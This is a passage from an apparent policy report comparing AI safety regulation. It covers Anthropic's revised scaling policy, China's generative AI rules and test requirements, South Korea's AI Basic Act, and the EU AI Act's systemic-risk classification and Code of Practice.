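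Developers also know their own models best, and they can try out safeguards before lawmakers have to choose among them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise company safety frameworks in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, makes this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He hoped the frameworks would push companies to work harder on safeguards and give regulators tested practices to adopt. He also defends the freedom to revise them, because a rigid promise made too early can commit a company to measures that do little for safety.

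Voluntary commitments can also apply across borders. The Seoul signatories in the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf accepted the same terms, which no national statute could have achieved in 2024. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

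The main objection to voluntary commitments is that companies break them when keeping them would hurt their business. A company will usually test a model anyway, if only to avoid an embarrassing launch, but if it delays a product, it may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can give the impression of action when nothing has changed. If the objection is sound, we would expect companies to keep only the promises that require little sacrifice.

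### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a good test of voluntary commitments because the company published both its promise and its reasons for dropping it. The first version, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

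The policy seems to have worked as long as the safeguards were manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of protection, aimed mainly at people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. It included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without the policy. He led the policy's 2026 rewrite, so he is hardly neutral, but he also says he is unsure that this work deserved all the effort it got.

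The next levels would have been much harder to meet because they implied protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic would then fall behind less careful rivals, which the company argues would be worse for safety. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, so it never had to choose between pausing and openly breaking its commitment.

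How firmly Anthropic had committed itself is disputed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause in the policy's earlier versions. At first the clause covered only extreme emergencies. The second version widened it, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky accepts that the company let people believe it was more tightly bound than it was. One reader who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another commenter objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

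In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it calls non-binding. Williams and Freund first reacted unfavourably to the change but came round to it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Such self-regulation can be lenient. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and its revised policy extended the limit to six months.

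Anthropic had also signed the Seoul text, which includes a promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. It is hard to say whether version 3.0 breaches that promise, because the text also allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, as Anthropic did.

The episode bears out part of the supporters' case, because Anthropic acted years before any law required it to and learned that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. International reach helped much less, since Anthropic did not trust its rivals to hold back even though rivals in several countries had signed the same text in Seoul. The critics' prediction about cost fits Anthropic well, and it fits other companies too. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on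 what competitors do. A binding rule would have applied to every competitor within its scope, and Anthropic could not have rewritten it alone.

### Legal force without an AI regulator

A voluntary commitment can still gain legal force if customers, insurers or courts rely on it. For example, a bank that buys access to a model can make the developer's safety framework a term of the contract. If the developer then ignores the framework, the bank may be able to claim damages or cancel. Other people harmed by the same failure usually cannot sue under the contract because they did not sign it.

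Governments can also make voluntary standards binding through their purchasing contracts. The US Department of Defense requires many of its contractors to follow cybersecurity guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not bind private companies on its own. A similar requirement for AI would apply only to developers that want government contracts.

Insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks certain safeguards, or charge it more, and a company can lose its policy if it gives a false answer on the application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber insurance policy, arguing that the customer had misstated how it protected its logins. However, insurers have as little data on catastrophic AI failures as regulators do, which makes it hard to set a sensible price.

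Consumer law covers promises that companies make to the public. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and in 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. In the EU, a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices covers companies that advertise that they follow a code of conduct and then break it. The broken commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. The companies' promise to the White House to report on each major new model might be firm enough, but "protecting children" would probably be too vague.

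Neither law easily applies to a company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, unless the company keeps advertising that promise. Some lawmakers have therefore given the frameworks legal weight. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice requires signatories to submit a framework to the AI Office.

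## China and South Korea: binding requirements written by regulators, 2023 to 2026

Chinese regulators issued binding rules for chatbots and other services that generate content in July 2023, eleven days before the White House announced its voluntary commitments. South Korea later passed a statute, which came into force in January 2026. In both countries the main text is short, and supporting documents contain most of the requirements for companies. A ministry or technical committee can rewrite these documents without going back to the legislature.

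### China's rules for public AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final text with six other regulators on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August. The regulators relied on existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, so they didn't need a new one. The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that builds a very capable model and keeps it in-house.

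Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The phrase roughly means services that could shape what people think or help them organise, which almost certainly includes general-purpose chatbots. By the regulator's count, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

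This filing works more like a licence than a notification. If a provider breaks the Measures and older laws set no penalty, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also inspect providers, make them explain their training data and algorithms, and have foreign services that break the rules blocked.

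The Measures do not define what counts as passing the Article 17 assessment. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards agency, set out the criteria in a February 2024 document developed with companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as the benchmark for the assessment.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) contains no penalties of its own and is enforced through the filing. A provider is expected to assess itself against the document, or hire an assessor, and submit the report. A provider can depart from a requirement if it proves its own method is equally safe, much as a European company can depart from a harmonised standard. But a provider that builds on another company's model must choose one that is already on file.

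### What a chatbot has to pass

A company preparing to file a chatbot under the 2024 document would test its answers as follows.

1. It writes a bank of test questions covering 31 types of risk, from inciting subversion to breaching privacy. The bank should hold at least 2,000 questions, and the company should update it monthly.
2. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so with 1,000 questions the model can give up to 100 bad answers. The company then repeats the test twice, once with keyword filters and once with a classification model (a program that sorts text into categories) as the judge.
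3. It draws at least 300 questions from a second bank, of questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of them, or 285 out of 300.
4. It draws at least 300 from a third bank, of questions that the model should answer. The model may refuse at most 5% of them, or 15 out of 300.

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The third bank has to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so the model must answer questions about them. The sample sizes and pass rates are requirements, but the size of each bank is only a recommendation.

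The 90% threshold is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass despite failing every question on one of them. TC260 recommends at least 50 questions on, for example, the promotion of terrorism. If a bank of 2,000 questions has exactly 50 on that risk, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25. A model could fail all 25 and still pass if it gave no more than 75 other bad answers.

### Recommended and mandatory standards

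The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China turned most of this material into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), in force since 1 November 2025. "GB" stands for the Chinese words for "national standard", and the "T" marks it as recommended. The 90% pass rate is in the main text, but the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are now in an appendix labelled "for reference".

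Although a company may in principle ignore a recommended standard, this one supports the filing process, as its introduction explains, so a company that ignored it would have to convince the regulator some other way before launching. That leaves companies much less freedom than those that signed the White House commitments had. But the standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and release models so quickly.

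Standards coded "GB" rather than "GB/T" are mandatory under China's Standardization Law. One of these is GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as a set of labelling rules from the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies. The rules create the duty to label, and the standard sets the format. On an image, the height of the characters in a visible label must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. Services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Inspectors can measure a label but may disagree about whether an answer "harms the national image", which may be one reason why regulators made the labelling standard mandatory and the standard covering such answers only a recommendation.

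### Political content and severe risks

Critics object that China's tests chiefly measure political content. The recommended minimums for the main question bank support this only in part:

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services | 14 | 280 |

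The first group includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Political questions therefore make up well under half of the minimum, although a company chooses the other 870 questions in a 2,000-question bank. The criticism is more convincing about what the tests omit, because they check answers for forbidden content but don't separately test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

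In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for people using AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or pass rate to the warning, and the paragraph was dropped from the 2025 standard.

Later Chinese texts on the subject are not binding. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers the loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the same month TC260 published a guide to grading and handling security incidents at generative AI services, which LexisNexis summarises in *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). For these risks, Chinese developers have at most made voluntary promises, such as the Seoul commitments that Zhipu signed.

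### South Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Act has separate rules for three kinds of AI. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. "High-impact" AI, used in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending, needs human oversight and a risk management plan. Article 32 imposes safety duties on "high-performance" AI, which is the closest South Korea comes to regulating systemic risk. A system can fall under both the high-impact and high-performance rules, as the Stimson Center notes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

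A company with a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. It must also submit the results to South Korea's Minister of Science and ICT, according to a summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan. The threshold for a high-performance system is 10²⁶ operations of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with one trillion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

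A model must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In January 2026 the government believed that no model anywhere met the test, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Officials called the safety duties a world first, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025. The think tank ITIF, in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), criticised compute thresholds as blunt and argued for judging companies by how their systems perform. As long as no model meets the test, companies avoid compliance costs, but the government receives no safety reports under Article 32.

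#### Decree, notice and guidelines

The Act leaves details such as the threshold to an enforcement decree, which the ministry drafts and the president issues. Ministry notices rank below the decree, and guidelines rank below the notices. One of the notices covers which systems the safety duties apply to. South Korea's constitution allows the president to issue binding decrees on matters that a statute delegates, and Baker Botts's *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* treats the enforcement decree as having legal force. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes both the decree and the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding, which is correct only for the guidelines.

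The Ministry of Science and ICT issued a first draft of the decree on 8 September 2025, according to ITIF. It took public comments on a later version, the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, from 12 November to 22 December. Two days after comments closed, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would leave the text largely unchanged. Some commenters had asked the ministry to suspend the duties. It refused but promised to enforce them leniently.

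#### Orders, fines and the grace period

If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem. The ministry can fine the company only if it ignores the order, and by no more than 30 million won (about $20,300). The Act requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, for example those with annual revenue of 1 trillion won. For a company of that size, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue, compared with the 3% that the European Commission can impose on a model provider. A large developer could treat such a fine as a minor expense, so the ministry depends on companies not wanting to defy an official order in public.

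The ministry has put off investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except where AI causes serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. The duties already apply, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo reminds companies in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on high-impact AI. A company that waits for the grace period to end before complying is therefore breaking the law, though it is unlikely to be fined.

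In October an Amazon Web Services official praised this approach, arguing that duties work best when guidance is already in place (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). His employer has an interest in gentle enforcement, but the confusion among companies gives his argument some support. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). In October a large business federation sent the ministry 19 requests, including calls for clearer rules on high-performance AI and on software that companies use only internally (조, *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*).

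The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, according to the daily 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026). The grace period will last at least until then, and the government has kept the option of extending it.

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage individual models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, much as the US stability council designates financial companies. Its sponsors argue that the present law has no adequate system for such models. In November a presidential committee decided that the government should generally amend the Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안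 등 7개 TF 가동*. The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten tasks for the national AI plan.

### How the two systems compare

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main safety requirement? | Offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Training compute of 10²⁶ operations, together with the other criteria |
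| Who writes the details? | TC260, with companies and universities | The ministry, in the draft decree, notices and guidelines |
| How long did they take? | About four months from the first draft of the 2024 document to the final text; 11 months for the 2025 standard | About four and a half months from the first draft of the decree to its entry into force |

Both countries impose requirements without evidence that a particular model is dangerous. China's trigger applies to a weak model behind a popular chatbot but not to a powerful one that a company uses only internally. South Korea's excludes any model below the compute threshold, however capable.

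Keeping the details out of the statute makes them quick to change, which suits a fast-moving technology. It also lets a committee remove something important without a legislative vote, as happened to TC260's warning about weapons and self-copying AI.

The two systems differ most in how a company can challenge the regulator's rules and decisions. The Interim Measures contain no appeal procedure. Under general Chinese law a company can ask for an administrative review of a penalty or sue over it, but it cannot sue to have the Measures themselves struck down. A developer also has a practical reason not to sue, because it will need the same regulator to accept its next filing. In South Korea a company can challenge a corrective order in court and argue in the same case that the decree goes beyond the Act. If it objects to a fine within 60 days, the fine lapses and a court decides the matter afresh.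 Investigations there are mostly on hold, so companies have had little to challenge so far.

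## The EU AI Act of 2024: how a model is classified as posing systemic risk

EU lawmakers left less to later documents than China or South Korea did. The AI Act itself sets the compute threshold, the procedure for classifying a model and the provider's main duties. The Commission has filled in much of the detail through non-binding guidelines.

### Two routes into the category

The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so a provider first has to work out whether its model is one. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but gives no figure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.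 This criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and in exceptional cases a model can qualify without meeting the criterion.

Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The first route requires no decision, because the Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. This threshold applies to every provider on the EU market, whereas companies that signed the Seoul commitments chose their own.

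### Working out the compute

The rule of thumb from the opening section, 6 × parameters × training tokens, puts two models of ordinary design on either side of the line:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold.
- 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold.

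The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move either of these models across the 10²⁵ threshold, but it could move the earlier example with 100 billion parameters, since adding 30% to its 9 × 10²⁴ gives 1.17 × 10²⁵.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, would take about 65 days to train the larger model.

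Both calculations can be too low if the provider counts only the main training run. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model), according to Recital 111 in the Act's preamble. The Commission's guidelines also include the compute used to generate synthetic examples that the provider discards, unless the data are public. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much compute as training on one. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model could therefore cross the threshold by generating about 26 trillion tokens of private data with it, or fewer if the provider then trained the model on many of them.

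Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count toward a model's total. When a smaller model is trained to learn from a larger one, a technique called distillation, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total either. This second exclusion is a weak point, since the smaller model may gain much of the larger one's ability while its total stays under the threshold.

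The guidelines also cover companies that adapt another company's model. As the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission assumes that such a company becomes a provider itself if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

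### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies allocate computing power well before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. A company planning the larger model above would have to notify the Commission, giving the compute figure and the method behind it, before it had a finished model to test.

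The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If it disputes that the model is among the most advanced, the Commission wants evidence such as benchmark scores, or forecast scores if training is not finished. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

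*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the criteria give the Commission a lot of discretion. The Commission declines to tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability because it expects that level to rise. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Under a voluntary framework, a company in doubt about its own model can resolve the doubt in its own favour. Anthropic, for instance, decided for itself what to do when it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold.

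If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk by its own decision. If it does so because the provider failed to give a required notification, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider for that failure. It can also designate a model that never crossed the threshold, and the duties then start when the provider learns of the decision.

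For a decision of this second kind the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the types of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
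- results on benchmarks and other tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact on the EU market presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

If 10,000 European businesses registered to use the 70-billion-parameter model, the presumption would settle the question of reach, but the model would stay outside the systemic-risk category until the European Commission weighed the criteria together and decided. In its published answers on general-purpose models, the Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps.

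Reach alone may not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 treats significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but recitals are not binding, and the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to those capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Annex XIII criteria remain tied to the most advanced models. A provider whose model was designated mainly for its popularity would have a respectable argument against the designation in court.

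#### The scientific panel's alert

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026. Under *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact point at the provider.

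An alert from the panel does not oblige the provider or the Commission to act. The Commission may investigate after informing the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. In this respect the panel resembles the European Systemic Risk Board, which can issue warnings about banks but cannot regulate them.

#### Leaving the category

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation based on Annex XIII once six months have passed. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

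Article 52 gives providers an express right to request reassessment only for designated models, not for models they notified that newer ones later overtook. A provider may present its arguments "with its notification", when the model is probably at its most advanced compared with others. This is awkward because the Commission itself expects the standard for "most advanced" to move. The Commission could presumably still lift the classification of a notified model.

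The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list is most useful to outsiders, such as businesses that build on a model, because they cannot easily calculate the model's training compute now that many developers no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount of data. A model can be subject to the duties without being on the list.

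### The duties in Article 55

All providers of general-purpose models have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They also have to keep technical documentation, although the Act exempts open-source models that meet certain conditions and pose no systemic risk. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

1. Evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and document that testing.
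2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties bind the provider by statute as soon as its model falls into the category, before the regulator issues anything. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have these duties even if it never sent its notification. In US finance, by contrast, the Federal Reserve took two years after GE Capital's designation to issue standards for it. EU lawmakers avoided that delay by writing the duties first, but they had to use general terms such as "adequate", which leave room for interpretation. Providers can show compliance through a code of practice or by other means.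 If the Commission doubts that a provider has done enough, it can use separate powers to conduct evaluations and order mitigation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that the duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anybody before 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. During that year, the duties still differed from the White House commitments because a provider could not withdraw from them and could face enforcement if it was still in breach when the year ended.

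When the duties begin is open to argument. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and expects providers to assess risks continuously from then on. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so a provider could argue that it has no duties until release. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, and that requiring notice during training would have little point if nothing else applied until release. The Commission's argument seems stronger for a model that later reaches the market. A model that a company uses only for its own research is probably outside the Act on either reading, however capable it is.

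### Whether capability is enough

Lawyers disagree about what the classification establishes. Article 51 appears to make capability sufficient for classification, since a model "shall be classified" if it meets either of two conditions, and the first mentions only capability. Recital 111 supports this reading, stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

Hacker and colleagues argue instead that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as the Act defines it. Otherwise, they say, a model with near-perfect guardrails would be classified as posing systemic risk merely because it is advanced.

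Article 52 gives them some support. It allows a provider to show that its model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", which would make little sense if capability alone decided the classification. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that highly capable models typically present systemic risks but that there may be exceptions. However, it rejects the guardrails example. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duty to reduce that risk. The Commission has the stronger argument here, because if good guardrails took a model out of the category, its provider would no longer have any duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

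The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to, because under both a provider can avoid the duties by proving that there is no systemic risk, and the duties apply without the Commission having to prove that there is one. It is uncertain what could count as proof, given that safeguards are excluded. The Act's definition requires that harm can spread at scale, so a provider that supplied its model to only a few customers might argue that this could not happen.

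For the same reason, classification is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The US stability council needed more than a year and thousands of pages to designate MetLife, and a court still found that it had not shown how bad the damage would be. A provider can place its own model in the EU category with one multiplication. Such a simple test is defensible as long as classification requires the provider to look for risks and manage them, but the Commission will need evidence about the particular model before it orders anything more specific.

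### ESM3: a possible gap

The threshold and the guidelines were designed around language models, but ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which helps researchers design new proteins. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale offers the 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions through an online service with safety filters.

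Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act ought to cover ESM3 but probably doesn't. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and untested by experiment, and they cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The case for regulating ESM3 therefore rests more on a plausible concern than on a demonstrated danger, though Article 55 exists partly to make providers investigate such concerns.

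The Commission can designate a model trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider. But the model must first be general-purpose, and the Act does not specify whether performing many different tasks within one science amounts to "significant generality". One recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify, which would favour including ESM3. The next recital gives text, audio, images and video as examples, but not biological sequences.

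In its guidelines, the Commission chose language output as the criterion for which models the rules cover, reasoning that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the rules include models of weather patterns or "physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to bring ESM3 under the rules.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because the guidelines allow an exception for a model that does not meet the criterion but still displays significant generality. The Commission could use the exception for ESM3 if it accepted that predicting structures, generating sequences and annotating functions are sufficiently distinct tasks. The guidelines also do not bind providers or the courts, so the Commission could rely on the Act's own definition. The Commission would be wise to explain any departure from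 the guidelines, since EU courts, like Judge Collyer in the MetLife case, expect an authority to give reasons when it does not follow its own published guidance.

The downloadable version of ESM3 is harder to bring under the Act than the paper suggests. Qureshi and colleagues credit the smallest model with 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the guidelines' figure for a general-purpose model. But they also report 771 billion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through that data would take a model with 1.4 billion parameters only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching the higher figure would take some 165 passes, so that figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the largest ESM3 fails the Commission's criterion only on language, while the downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, fails on compute as well.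 EvolutionaryScale might also invoke the Act's exemption for models developed solely for scientific research, though less easily for versions that it licenses commercially.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under a broad reading of "general-purpose", or revise its guidelines to recognise generality within a single field. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be classified as posing systemic risk, or they could use other laws, such as export controls and the planned EU Biotech Act. They favour designation together with revised guidelines. This would be quickest but would depend heavily on a broad reading of "general". An amendment would take longer but give a court less reason to object. None of the four remedies would recover the copies of the small model that people have already downloaded.

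### Changing the threshold

The Commission can use delegated acts to amend the 10²⁵ threshold, add benchmarks or other indicators of capability, and update the Annex XIII criteria. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt such acts when they are necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art.

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of the Act as at 27 July 2026, and that month's amending regulation did not change Article 51. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

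The review has no obvious answer, because technical progress gives reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. If better methods let developers get the same ability from a third of the compute, a model trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations can do what once took 10²⁵, and only a lower threshold would cover it. But the category is meant for the most advanced models, and as developers spend more on training, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers more models that are well behind the leaders. That is a reason to raise it. Adding benchmarks would address the problem more directly, but a company would then have to test a model, or forecast its scores, before knowing whether it would be classified as posing systemic risk.

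## The EU Code of Practice of 2025: a voluntary text with legal consequences

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk but leaves open how they should do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies much of that detail, including how many days a company has to report a cyberattack. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it affects how a company shows that it complies with the Act and what the Commission checks first.

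### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the others on risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. The last three groups produced the safety and security chapter, which is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk. Developers could comment on the drafts and attend their own workshops, but the experts decided the wording, whereas the White House commitments of 2023 contained only what the companies were willing to promise.

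According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. By then the text had become shorter and looser. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included key performance indicators for its measures, and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk. The final version of the systemic-risk chapter has ten commitments and no indicators.

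Some of that is only merging and tidying. But the final version also gives less detail on what a company's risk framework should include and relies more on general principles, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that some members of the European Parliament complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and of weaker risk assessment. Under the final text, a company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

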